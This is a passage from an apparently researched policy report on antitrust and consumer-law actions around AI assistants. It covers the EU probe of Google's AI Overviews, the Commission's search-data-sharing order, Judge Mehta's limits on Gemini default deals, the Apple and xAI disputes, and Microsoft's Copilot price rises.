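AI answers take much of their material from news sites and other publishers. Almost every website lets Google's crawler in, because it would lose most of its search visitors if it disappeared from Google's index. Until recently, a publisher that wanted to keep its articles out of AI Overviews also had to block the text previews under its ordinary links, which makes people less likely to click on those links.

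Publishers object that Google uses their work to write answers that people read instead of visiting their sites. They want to be able to refuse or be paid, and most don't want to put a model of their own in the answer box, as a rival AI developer might. The outcome still matters to rival developers, because several of them pay publishers for licences and large sites often block their crawlers. Google may therefore be getting for free an input that its competitors have to buy.

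On 9 December 2025 the Commission opened an Article 102 investigation into whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers by using their content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate payment, and without letting them refuse this use while keeping their place in search. Google has since introduced an opt-out. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission sent publishers questions about it, with answers due by 28 August. The Commission also asked whether they planned to use the opt-out, and *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (The News International, 2026) mentions questions about the commercial factors in that choice.

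Those factors may explain why few publishers would leave. As an invented example, suppose ten news sites cover the same story and each gets 100 visits from Google when there is no AI answer. With an AI answer that links to all ten, each gets 60. If one site opts out, Gemini writes the answer from the other nine, and the site that left gets 55, because the answer still satisfies many readers and no longer links to that site. If all ten leave, there is nothing to summarise and each gets 100 again. A site that leaves alone loses visits, so all ten may stay even though they would be better off leaving together. The opt-out would work better for a publisher with information that nobody else has.

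This is one reason publishers also ask for money. In August 2026 a French press association asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews, which had launched in France only on 22 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). On 29 October five French publishers' groups also complained to the Commission. Their public statement contains no traffic figures and names no legal basis, though they say they are submitting evidence to the Commission (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*).

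Türkiye has gone further than the EU so far. Rijo (2026) reports in *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* that an interim order of 8 October lets news sites leave AI Overviews and AI Mode while staying in ordinary search. Google must also not discriminate against them, and must offer them terms based on the value of their content.

Google could weaken its defence on self-preferencing if it licensed articles on a large scale. The Commission treated Google's sports results as a distinct service because Google built them mostly from licensed data rather than from a search of the open web. An AI answer that Gemini wrote mainly from licensed articles would look more like those sports results. Google therefore has a legal reason, as well as a financial one, to keep relying on the open web.

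#### Britain and the United States

Britain has largely avoided the question of whether AI answers are a separate service. In October 2025 its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, the British counterpart to gatekeeper status. The designation includes AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant. The CMA can write specific rules for anything the designation covers, so it can regulate AI answers without first proving that they are distinct from search.

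In January 2026 the CMA proposed requiring Google to rank results fairly, let publishers keep their content out of AI features in search, and credit publishers properly in AI answers. The British approach can fit the problem more closely than Article 6(5), but Google's duties then depend on what the CMA writes, so companies and publishers cannot learn them from the statute in advance.

American publishers have had to challenge AI Overviews in court. Chegg, a homework-help company, sued Google in February 2025, saying that AI Overviews had reduced its traffic and revenue. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued that September. Penske argues that Google makes publishers supply content for AI answers as a condition of appearing in search, which Penske depends on. Google calls the claims meritless and says that AI Overviews send visitors to a wider range of sites.

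Both companies start with an advantage because a federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search. They still have to show that this particular conduct is unlawful. American courts rarely object to a monopolist merely offering bad terms, so the plaintiffs must show that Google's terms harm competition in some market, for example by making it harder for independent sites to compete with Google's answers.

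### How many clicks are lost?

The Pew study used browsing records from 900 American adults who had agreed to share them. Among about 69,000 Google searches in March 2025, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to a page with an AI summary and in 15% of visits to a page without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to a page with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

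In a thousand searches, that is about 80 clicks on ordinary results instead of 150, plus perhaps ten on links in the summary. But the summary did not cause the whole difference. Google shows summaries more often for long queries and for questions, and someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may never have intended to visit a website. Google called the method flawed and the set of searches unrepresentative.

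A better design compares matching pages with and without AI Overviews. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares English Wikipedia articles, whose readers had started to see AI Overviews, with articles on the same subjects in four languages where the feature had not yet arrived. Across about 161,000 pairs, AI Overviews reduced daily traffic to the English articles by about 15%. The fall was smaller for science and technology than for culture, perhaps because a short summary is less likely to be enough for them.

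The comparison could mislead if readers of English turned to ChatGPT sooner than readers of the other languages, because some of the decline would then be due to ChatGPT. Wikipedia articles are also the kind of page a summary replaces most easily, whereas many people visit a news site for the latest on a story. The 15% is therefore a reasonable estimate for encyclopedic pages but a weak guide to *Rolling Stone*'s losses.

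Google said in August 2025, without publishing data, that total clicks from its search results to websites were roughly stable compared with a year earlier, and that the clicks had become more valuable because people were less likely to go straight back to the results. This could be true even if publishers are right that they are losing clicks. If people search 10% more and click 9% less often per search, the total hardly changes, but sites that answer simple questions may lose heavily while forums and video sites gain.

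Fewer clicks also do not necessarily mean worse service. A person who finds the answer on the results page saves time, and the Commission itself has said that a long look at a direct answer may be the best available sign that the user was satisfied. Readers would suffer later if publishers earned too little to keep producing the pages that Gemini summarises, but none of these studies measures that effect.

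### What Google has to share from its searches

Google's AI answers also benefit from its search data. For decades Google has recorded what people type, which results they see and where they click. A chatbot without such records has more trouble finding the right page. The Commission argues that ChatGPT, Claude and the assistant of the French company Mistral have innovative models, but that this data makes Google's chatbots better at retrieving web content.

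Article 6(11) of the DMA requires Google to share search data with rival search engines. Google has offered a dataset since March 2024, but PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026) reports that only one company had taken a licence, which covered a small sample. The specification decision of 16 July 2026 replaces that offer.

| | Google's offer from 2024 | The Commission's terms |
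|---|---|---|
| Which queries | Those that at least 30 signed-in users typed in identical words | Those made up of words, names and numbers that more than 50 signed-in users have used |
| Unique queries removed by this rule | 90 to 100% | 10 to 20% |
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | As fresh as technically feasible, but at least 7 days |
| What users did | Number of clicks | Also the order of clicks, viewing time and scrolling |
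| AI chatbots | Excluded | Included if they search the web |
| Price | €1.50 to €9 per thousand queries | Cost of sharing plus a limited return |

Rare queries are more valuable than common ones, because every search engine receives a common query such as "weather" often enough to learn what people want. A small search engine may never have received a question about the bus from one Dublin suburb to another, and Google's rule would have removed that query.

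The new dataset includes searches that produced AI Overviews, but only the first question of each AI Mode conversation. The Commission also considers Gemini a way into Google Search but has left the sharing of Gemini's data for later talks. Google therefore keeps, for now, the chats in which people refine their requests, which might be the most useful data for improving a rival assistant.

#### Which chatbots qualify

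To qualify, a chatbot must have a search function that can look through the web and return results. Its maker must have offered search in the EU for two years or, if it is younger than that, have raised more than €50 million. The chatbot also needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. Google wanted a higher minimum, but the Commission refused, though it accepted that some genuine newcomers will have fewer than 50,000 users.

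Recipients may use the data to improve their search, including the search that a chatbot uses for grounding. They may not train a general-purpose AI model on it, build advertising profiles or copy Google's results. Google can forbid them to answer users straight from the dataset. An assistant that buys search results from another company would gain little, because it has no search engine of its own to improve. A company building its own engine stands to gain most, and PPC Land mentions an unnamed one whose engine is meant to handle about 80% of its traffic. An analyst in a PPC Land report on the order expects established American engines such as Bing and DuckDuckGo to use the data before smaller European ones can.

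#### How Google must hide who searched

The danger is easy to illustrate. In 2006 the internet company AOL released search records in which a number replaced each user's name, and outsiders could identify people by combining everything that one number had searched for. The Commission therefore tries to stop anyone from linking a person's searches together. Google must change the data in four steps:

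1. It removes account names, internet addresses and the exact time of each search, though not the day.
2. It removes queries that contain anything rare, such as a private person's full name, and the longest 5% of queries in each language.
3. It keeps the location, language and device of a search only if at least 1,000 signed-in users share that combination on the same day. If too few do, it gives the country instead of the region, and if that is still too few it deletes the record.
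4. It links no more than three searches by one person, and only where one clearly follows from another.

A query such as "plumber maria kowalska leuven" would be removed at the second step unless more than 50 users had searched for that name. Contracts also require a recipient to keep the data apart from its other records, delete it after 13 months and never try to identify anyone. An independent auditor must check the recipient's safeguards before the recipient gets any data, again within six months of starting, and then every year.

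Google objects that data are either anonymous or not when they leave its computers, and that a contract cannot make them anonymous afterwards. It also says that the recipients run search engines and share many users with it, so they could match the records with their own. In April 2026 Google told the press that its security team had linked searches in the draft dataset to named people in less than two hours. The Commission replied that Google had picked the worst cases, used experts with unlimited computing power and left out the contractual safeguards. Since the draft, the Commission has also raised the minimum group in the third step from 50 to 1,000.

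The European Commission's own tests are only partly reassuring. In a group of 5,000 records, its experts could correctly group very similar searches about half the time. Its report first put this at 20%, but Google found the mistake. The experts did little better than guessing with searches on unrelated subjects, which would reveal most about a person. Most people will also be in much larger groups, as the Commission says 95% of users will share theirs with at least 29,000 others. The remaining risk looks small for most people, but this estimate is based on attacks by two experts. The Commission has promised to review the measures every two years.

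Google also tried to shape the public consultation by contacting more than 60 outside parties, and it confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part. The Commission says it still judged every submission on its merits.

#### The price, and Google's appeal

Google wanted to charge what the data are worth. Under its old prices, a large company would have paid about €9.9 million for a full quarter's European data. The Commission allows Google to charge only the extra cost of preparing and sending the data, plus a return no higher than its cost of capital, reasoning that Google collects the data anyway to run its search engine. Google may add a margin if the recipient is itself as large as a gatekeeper, as OpenAI could well be. Although Google argued here for a price based on value, it pays nothing for most of the articles its AI answers draw on.

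Google has challenged the order in the EU's General Court and asked the court to suspend it in the meantime, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). A suspension matters more here than in most competition cases because nobody can take the data back once several companies have trained their search engines on them. Unless the court grants the suspension, Google must set its prices and start sharing data in January 2027.

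## American limits on Gemini deals, and Apple's choice of assistant

In the 2024 ruling that Chegg and Penske Media rely on in their lawsuits, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington found that Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and network operators billions of dollars over more than a decade to make its search engine the default. He held that these agreements unlawfully protected Google's monopolies in search and in the text advertisements that appear with search results. In deciding what Google had to change, he also set rules for the contracts that put Gemini on other companies' devices.

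Under the agreements, iPhone users could still choose another search engine, but Madhavi Singh of Yale Law School notes in Bloomberg Government's *Google–Apple Gemini Deal Underscores Tech's Antitrust Catch-22* (2026) that almost none did. Mehta held that a contract is exclusive in effect if it closes off a significant share of the routes to users, even if others remain open. The agreements also deprived rivals of queries, and so of the data that search engines learn from.

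### How a search case came to cover a chatbot

The government sued Google in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT launched. No witness at the main trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing made it a central issue. Mehta wrote in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 2 September that tens of millions of people were by then using assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to find information they had previously looked for with search engines. He saw these products as the most likely challengers Google had faced in years, and he feared that Google would shut them out by using its old contracts to place Gemini where it had placed Search.

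Google objected that the government had never accused it of monopolising chatbots. Mehta answered that a court may forbid conduct of the same type as the illegal conduct, even if it involves a different product. The Microsoft litigation was a precedent, because courts there extended the limits beyond web browsers to newer software that could play a similar role. Once the government has proved a violation, a judge should also resolve doubts about a remedy in its favour.

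American law therefore limits Google's contracts for Gemini, although no court has found Google dominant in that kind of product. The DMA lets the Commission impose such limits without proving dominance, but American enforcers normally can't do so unless the company has already lost a related case. Apple, Meta and Microsoft are not subject to these limits, and Google would no longer be if it got the search ruling overturned on appeal.

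Mehta entered the final judgment on 5 December 2025 and explained its wording in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). The government wanted the rules to cover every Google product that uses generative AI, which would have included tools in Google Photos and Gmail. He limited them to products for which answering questions on a wide range of subjects from public information is a main function. That definition covers the Gemini app but not a feature that only drafts replies in Gmail. He also excluded Chromebooks, because the Chrome browser is practically their whole interface.

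### What Google can ask of a phone maker

Suppose a phone maker wants Google Maps, YouTube and the Play Store on a new model, and OpenAI offers to pay for ChatGPT to be the preinstalled assistant. The judgment restricts what Google can do in response:

- Google cannot withhold Maps, YouTube or the Play Store unless the maker also takes Gemini.
- Google cannot make its payments for one product, such as Search, depend on the maker also installing Gemini.
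- Google cannot forbid the maker to install ChatGPT next to Gemini.
- Google can pay for Gemini to be the default, but the contract must end within a year.

Two phones of the same model count as different devices, so the maker could also sell some with Gemini as the default and others with ChatGPT.

#### The argument over Maps and YouTube

Google accepted that it could not make access to Maps or YouTube conditional on carrying Search or Chrome. For Gemini, it proposed a narrower promise covering only Search, Chrome and the Play Store. Mehta called the difference "a semantic head fake", because the narrower promise would have let Google withhold Maps from phone makers that did not carry Gemini.

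Google's lawyer John Schmidtlein defended the narrower version at a hearing in October 2025. He said neither Maps nor YouTube was a monopoly product and Google had no market power in AI assistants. He described the market as young and competitive, said Microsoft was doing the same with its Copilot assistant, and argued that a broad ban might stop Google from finding new ways to serve customers. Digital Watch's *Google fights to bundle Gemini AI with Maps and YouTube* also reports his argument that bundling would give people a consistent AI experience across Google's apps.

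The Justice Department and the states wanted the same limits for Gemini as for Search. Phone makers had renewed Google's search contracts without seriously considering anyone else, and the remedies were designed partly to prevent the same thing from happening with AI products. Mehta agreed to the limits. He had seen no evidence that Microsoft made other applications conditional on Copilot, and he said the purpose of the judgment was to let others compete effectively, whether or not it left Google on equal terms with them.

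Google has a serious point about market power, because an ordinary tying claim depends on power over the main product, and Mehta did not find that Google has such power over Maps or YouTube. But a phone maker may need several Google apps at once, and losing even one could make its phones harder to sell. The ban is easier to justify as a precaution against a company that has broken the law with similar contracts than as a general rule for every maker of popular apps.

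Google also wanted the rule to cover only written conditions in agreements. The government claimed that Google had reserved the right, in a meeting, to refuse the Play Store to makers that did not take its search products. Google denied this and said it was certain that it would not impose such conditions. Mehta replied that Google should then have no objection to an order forbidding them, and he banned both written and unwritten conditions.

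#### Why contracts must end after a year

Google was willing to give its partners a yearly right to leave a longer contract without a fee. The government answered that Google could still make leaving unattractive, for instance by raising its payments every year. In a hypothetical contract, Google pays a phone maker $10 million in the first year, $20 million in the second and $30 million in the third. After the first year, a rival offers $22 million a year for the remaining two. That is more than Google would pay in the second year, but the maker would get $44 million in total by switching and $50 million by staying, so it stays.

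Under the judgment, the contract ends after the first year and Google has to bid again. Mehta wanted rivals to know when each agreement would expire so that they could prepare an offer. Google complained that the limit also restricts its partners, who might prefer the security of a longer deal. Mehta accepted that it affects them but thought this was unavoidable, because the agreements had closed the market to rivals.

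### What the judge refused

The government won most of the arguments about contracts but lost most of those about changing Google itself.

| Issue | What the government wanted | What Google wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Google sells it | Google keeps it | Google keeps it |
| Android | Sale if other remedies fail | Google keeps it | Google keeps it |
| Payments for defaults | Ban | Allow | Allowed |
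| Maps or YouTube conditional on Gemini | Ban | Allow | Banned |
| Length of default contracts | One year | Longer, with a yearly exit | One year |
| Google favouring its own products | Ban | Allow | Allowed |
| Search data for rivals | Share | Do not share | Share a narrower set |
| Duration of the judgment | Up to 10 years | 3 years | 6 years |

Mehta thought the government had overreached in seeking the sale of Chrome and Android, which Google had not used to impose the illegal restrictions. He also found no legal or factual basis for a ban on self-preferencing, so Google can make Gemini the assistant on its own Pixel phones and promote it in Search and Chrome. He refused to require choice screens, which ask users to pick a product from a list. He thought courts should avoid designing products, and he saw no proof that the screens had helped rival search engines.

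The data remedy resembles the European order on search data. Google must give qualified competitors part of its index of web pages and records of how people use its results. Mehta said companies such as OpenAI should have no trouble qualifying. A recipient must show every year that it still plans to compete, because Google feared that some companies might misuse the data.

The refusal to ban payments matters most for Gemini. Suppose a start-up would earn $4 a year from each person who uses its assistant as the default on a phone. Google would earn only $3 from Gemini as the default, but it would also keep $5 of search advertising that it would lose if people asked the start-up's assistant instead. Google could therefore pay up to $8 per user for the position and the start-up no more than $4, so Google could win every yearly auction with the less profitable assistant.

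Mehta allowed the payments because ending them would almost certainly hurt the companies that receive them, some severely, and their customers. A ban might also have let Google keep the defaults without paying for them. Singh recalls evidence that Microsoft had offered Apple all of Bing's search revenue, and that Apple concluded no price would justify switching. If Apple would have kept Google anyway, a ban would mainly have moved money from Apple to Google. The same might not hold for assistants, because ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are closer in quality than Google and Bing were in search. Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case* quotes Mehta as saying he is prepared to reconsider a payment ban if competition does not substantially recover.

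### The appeals

When the remedies came out, the Department of Justice said it had won "significant remedies", but both sides have since appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the government asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that lets Google share advertising revenue with Apple and others. According to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, the states argue that without such a ban Google would stay "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct."

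Google wants the court to throw out the whole case. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes its central argument: "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." On this view, Apple and others chose Google because it had the best search engine, and paying them for the position was ordinary competition. The evidence about Bing supports this argument. But if Google would have won the default on quality alone, it is harder to explain why it paid billions and insisted on terms that stopped partners from giving rivals even part of the space.

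In October the two sides jointly asked the appeals court to give the case priority and hear it as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are still arguing before Mehta about how to carry out the judgment. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google complains the government is demanding measures Mehta never ordered.

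If Google wins completely on appeal, the limits on Gemini would be removed, because they depend on the finding about search. If the government wins on payments, the limits could become tighter, because the ban that Mehta declined to impose would have covered payments for Gemini as well as Search.

Critics think the remedies were too mild. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, points out that a second judge, Leonie Brinkema, found that Google had broken the law in advertising technology but also declined to break it up. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs for the government in both cases. For AI assistants, the criticism is strongest on payments and weaker on Chrome, because selling the browser would not have stopped Google from buying the default on a Samsung phone.

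### Apple's use of outside models

Apple controls the iPhone as tightly as Google controls Android, but it has relied on other companies for much of its AI. Since December 2024, Siri has been able to pass a question to ChatGPT if the user agrees. A January 2026 deal with Google makes Gemini the basis for Apple's AI features, including Siri.

Siri asks users before it sends a question to ChatGPT, and they know which company is answering. Gemini, by contrast, works underneath Siri, and Singh thought it unclear whether users would ever be able to replace it with another model. People can download the ChatGPT or Claude app, but outside Japan they cannot assign it to the iPhone's side button in place of Siri.

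Initial reports described the Gemini deal as non-exclusive, meaning Apple can use other models too. This does not reassure Singh, because users were also free to leave Google Search and hardly anyone did. A defender of the deal would compare Gemini to a camera lens, since Apple also chooses its lens supplier without asking users. Singh argues that the comparison fails if AI models are general infrastructure, like search engines or operating systems, that shapes what people learn and buy.

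The deal's effect on competition depends partly on why Apple chose Gemini, and the terms of the contract are not public. If Apple pays Google for the model, it has good reason to choose the best one available and switch when a better one appears, because a better model helps it sell phones. If Google pays Apple, as it did for search, the money gives Apple a reason to choose Gemini even when another model is better. In the search case, Mehta found that Google's payments had weakened Apple's incentive to build its own search engine. Singh expects the Gemini deal to have a similar effect on Apple's work on AI models, which could happen whichever company pays.

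The deal may also give Google data. Ten Eyck, in *Did the DOJ already destroy Google's AI Advantage?*, writes that it gives Google continued access to Apple users' data through Siri. But Apple and Google announced that Apple's AI features would keep running on Apple's devices and Apple's own cloud system. If they do, Google learns much less from Siri's users than it learned from searches in Safari, and the deal does less to help it improve Gemini at its rivals' expense.

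#### Does the judgment cover the Siri deal?

Mehta's rules for Apple are stricter than Google proposed. Google must negotiate separately for each place on each device where Apple could set a default, such as Safari, Siri and the Spotlight search bar. It cannot pay for Gemini in one place on condition that Apple also uses it in another. Google objected that its old contract had only prevented Apple from choosing different search engines for private browsing or for different types of device. Mehta replied that a remedy can cover more than the illegal conduct.

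These rules do not clearly cover the Siri deal. They apply to placing a Google AI product as a default, and Siri remains Apple's product even when Google's model writes the answers. Google could argue that it has supplied a component and that Apple has placed only its own assistant. The government could reply that the judgment defines AI products broadly enough to include a service that answers questions, whatever its name. It is also unclear whether the rules would cover a deal that linked payments for Search in Safari to the use of Gemini in Siri, because Mehta described the rules as covering the same product in several places.

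Even if the rules do not apply, the government could bring a new case against the deal, but it would face what Singh calls antitrust's "catch-22". A plaintiff has to show harm to competition, and the market for AI models looks competitive while ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all strong. By the time the harm is visible, the default may already have given Gemini a lasting advantage. Mehta avoided this problem with the Gemini app only because Google had already lost the search case.

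### xAI's suit against Apple and OpenAI

In August 2025 Elon Musk's companies X Corp, which runs the social network X, and xAI, which makes the assistant Grok, sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas for billions of dollars. JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs put Apple's share of American smartphones at 65% and OpenAI's share of AI chatbots at 80%, and accused both defendants of violating the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law.

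X and xAI made two main complaints. They said the ChatGPT integration was exclusive and made ChatGPT the only real choice within Apple's own AI features. They also said Apple favoured ChatGPT over Grok and other rivals in the apps its App Store promoted. According to Particle's *Judge Lets Musk's X/xAI Antitrust Case Against Apple and OpenAI Proceed*, the defence argued that there was no exclusive deal, that people could use any other chatbot through an app or a browser, and that Apple was entitled to begin with one partner. OpenAI also called the case part of a pattern of harassment by Musk, who co-founded the company and later left. In May 2026 a jury rejected a separate claim he had brought against the company.

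Mehta's reasoning supports xAI's argument about exclusivity, because he held that a contract can foreclose rivals without excluding them completely. But Google's defaults covered the places where most searches begin, whereas most people reach AI assistants through separate apps or browsers. xAI would therefore have had to show that Siri was an important route to users, which was hard in 2025 and may become easier as Siri improves. The Gemini deal weakened the claim further, because Apple chose OpenAI's largest competitor as the basis for Siri while the lawsuit was still running, so its agreement with OpenAI can't have restricted it much.

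The App Store complaint depended more on facts only Apple could supply, such as how its staff select apps to promote. Apple's motive is not obvious, since it takes a commission on subscriptions sold through its store whichever assistant people choose. In Europe, a complaint like this would fit the DMA's duty to offer fair access to app stores better than its ban on self-preferencing, because ChatGPT is not Apple's product.

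Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the case in November 2025. According to Reuters' *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now* (2025), he stressed that he was not ruling on the merits and would consider disputed facts later. MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements* (2025) reports that he put the case on a four-week trial list starting on 19 October 2026.

Apple left the case before that. On 14 September 2026 the Musk companies asked the court to dismiss their claims against it. Nobody has disclosed what the two sides agreed, according to Constantin's *xAI dismisses its Apple claims* (2026). OpenAI asked for the terms the next day, arguing that they might undermine the claims still pending against it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*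 reports that the court refused because it found the settlement irrelevant to those claims.

The claims against OpenAI survived the settlement, but they matter less for understanding platforms, because Apple controlled the phone and the App Store. Apple left the case, so no American court has ruled on whether a phone maker may give one outside assistant a privileged place.

*Apple sues OpenAI over 'pervasive' theft of trade secrets* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Apple accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets to "jumpstart its hardware efforts". The phone maker in the earlier example had reason to exclude a rival that makes both a popular assistant and its own devices, because such a rival could weaken the phone itself. Apple may therefore become less willing to give ChatGPT a place in Siri, however good its model is.

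### Contract and ownership

A phone may have a built-in assistant because of a contract or because one company owns both the phone and the assistant. The legal limits on these two arrangements are very different, though the choice between them makes little difference to the user.

| Arrangement in the United States | Basis | Limits on it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini on Google's Pixel phones | Ownership | None in the judgment, since Mehta refused a ban on self-preferencing |
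| Gemini on a Samsung phone | Contract | Ends within a year, cannot exclude rivals or depend on other Google apps |
| ChatGPT in Siri | Contract | None from xAI's suit, which Apple settled |
| Gemini underneath Siri | Contract | Unclear whether the judgment applies |

American courts have found contracts easier to control than products because a judge can shorten an agreement or strike out a clause without redesigning anything. That could give companies a reason to prefer ownership to contracts. If Google has to bid every year for a place on other makers' phones, it has more reason to sell its own, where no rival can bid for the position. Under European law, Google must open the same Android functions on its own phones as on other makers' phones.

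Contracts leave more room for change than ownership does. In just over a year, Apple let Siri consult ChatGPT and then chose Gemini as the basis for Siri, and it might later replace Gemini with a better or cheaper model. Nobody can make Meta a similar offer to replace its own assistant behind the blue circle in WhatsApp. But only a few companies have the money and computing power to compete for an Apple contract, which requires serving hundreds of millions of phones, and phone owners do not choose the winner.

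## Copilot in Microsoft 365 and Windows

Microsoft can put its assistant, Copilot, in front of office workers through the programs it owns, whereas Google has to bid for a place on other makers' phones. Microsoft sells Word, Excel, Outlook and the meeting app Teams together as a subscription called Microsoft 365 (some business versions are still called Office 365). According to the CMA, more than 15 million people in Britain alone use Microsoft's business software at work. Microsoft offers them several versions of Copilot.

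| Version | Who gets it | Extra charge | What it works from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot app | Windows users | None | Mainly the web |
| Copilot in household plans | Personal and Family subscribers | Part of a dearer plan | The web and the user's own documents |
| Copilot Chat | Staff on most business licences | None | Mainly the web |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Staff whose employer buys it | $30 per person per month at launch | The employer's emails, meetings and files |

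Copilot first used OpenAI's models. In September 2025 Microsoft also began offering business customers Anthropic's Claude models for some tasks, and it now trains models of its own. Microsoft is therefore favouring its assistant, whichever company's model it uses. Anthropic supplies Copilot and also sells a competing assistant, Claude Enterprise. An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) told the CMA that Microsoft's marketing compares the two assistants and stresses Copilot's better access to a company's own data. People can use Anthropic's models in Word through Copilot, but Microsoft keeps the customer relationship and can change supplier.

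### The Australian case

On 31 October 2024 Microsoft added Copilot to its household plans in Australia and announced higher prices for them. It did the same in other countries in January 2025. Existing subscribers could keep their old plan at the old price under a new name, "Classic", but Microsoft's emails about the change did not mention this option.

| Annual plan | Without Copilot | With Copilot | Difference |
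|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, Australia | A$109 | A$159 | A$50 (46%) |
| Family, Australia | A$139 | A$179 | A$40 (29%) |
| Personal, Britain | £59.99 | £84.99 | £25 (42%) |

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft in the Federal Court in October 2025, alleging that the company had misled about 2.7 million customers. The ACCC's announcement, *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, describes a typical subscriber whose plan was due for renewal on 19 April 2025. An email in January told her that Microsoft was adding AI features and that the price would rise to A$159. A second email, a few days before renewal, gave the new price and told her she could cancel. She would have seen the offer to stay at A$109 only if she had gone to her account page, clicked "Cancel subscription" and continued to the next screen.

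A company does not normally have to advertise its cheapest product, but the ACCC claims that Microsoft, in two emails and a blog post, falsely presented paying more or leaving as the only options when there was a third. It also alleges that Microsoft deliberately hid the third option to get more people onto the more expensive plans.

Microsoft first replied that "consumer trust and transparency are top priorities" and that it was reviewing the claim, according to TweakTown's *Australian government sues Microsoft for 'deliberately' hiding Copilot-free Microsoft 365 plans*. In November 2025 it emailed Australian subscribers an apology, conceded it could have been clearer about the plans without AI, and offered to refund the difference to those who moved to Classic by the end of the year. The apology does not establish whether the earlier messages broke the law, and no judgment or settlement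 is known as of early December 2026.

If all 2.7 million customers paid yearly and renewed once at the higher price, Microsoft collected an extra A$108 million to A$135 million. The maximum penalty for each breach is the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit from the conduct, or, if the court cannot work out the benefit, 30% of Microsoft's adjusted turnover over the period. The benefit could be smaller than the extra revenue, because many subscribers might have wanted Copilot or might not have bothered to switch. If one in four would have chosen Classic, the benefit was about A$27 million to A$34 million. The number who would have switched could therefore matter almost as much as whether the emails were misleading.

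#### Why the regulator did not allege tying

The ACCC enforces competition law as well as consumer law, so it could have investigated tying. It would have had to define a market and show that Microsoft had substantial power in it and that adding Copilot was likely to harm competition. Showing likely harm would have been hard in 2025, when ChatGPT had far more users than Copilot. Under consumer law, the court mainly has to read three messages and decide what an ordinary subscriber would have understood.

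The Classic plan also weakens a tying claim. Under the conditions from the EU's media player ruling, tying requires that customers cannot get the main product without the added one, and Australian subscribers could get Microsoft 365 without Copilot by choosing Classic. The plan's existence, which is central to the consumer case, is therefore a defence in a competition case. A competition lawyer might answer that a plan customers cannot find gives them no real choice. That argument is stronger for new customers, because Microsoft does not offer them Classic, according to *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026).

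The ACCC's chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, called the Office programs "essential in many people's lives" and said that they had few substitutes. She was explaining why few people would have clicked "cancel" just to see what happened, though the same points could have supported an argument about market power.

The law the ACCC sued under limits what the case can achieve. If the ACCC wins, subscribers may get money back and Microsoft may pay a penalty, but Copilot can stay in the main plan as long as Microsoft describes the alternative clearly. Makers of other assistants would gain only indirectly, if some of the people who dropped Copilot spent the savings on a competing product.

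Britain's CMA is also investigating Microsoft under consumer law. In a case opened on 27 July, it is examining whether Microsoft gave household subscribers clear information about their options before renewal (*Microsoft*, 2026). Existing subscribers had Copilot free for the rest of their term, then moved to the more expensive plan unless they opted out. The CMA has made no finding and says it will give an update by the end of the year. Subscription Insider's *UK CMA Investigates Microsoft 365 Copilot Price Changes* also lists an Italian investigation into the subscription prices.

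### What the Teams commitments required

The European Commission treated an earlier addition to the same software as suspected tying. Microsoft began including Teams in its business suites in 2017, and in July 2020 Slack, which makes a competing workplace chat service, complained. Microsoft started selling suites without Teams in Europe in October 2023, but the Commission said the following June that this did not go far enough. On 12 September 2025 it accepted a set of commitments and made them binding:

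- Microsoft must offer its suites without Teams at a lower price. After competitors and customers commented on its first proposal, it widened the price difference by 50% for some suites.
- Customers on long contracts may switch to the versions without Teams.
- Rivals of Teams get better interoperability with Microsoft's other products, including Word, Excel and PowerPoint.
- Customers in Europe can take their Teams messages with them to another service.

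The commitments last seven years, except for those on interoperability and on moving data, which last ten. Microsoft paid no fine, and the Commission did not find that it had broken the law.

The reasoning in the decision is still relevant to Copilot. According to the anonymous provider of AI services, which quotes the decision, the Commission thought that customers' ability to use two services at once did not help rivals much, because most customers "tend to centralise on one product over time". They were likely to settle on Teams, since it was already installed and seemed free. The provider presents these points as findings, but in a decision that accepts commitments they are only a preliminary view, which no court has tested.

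### Would the same remedy fit Copilot?

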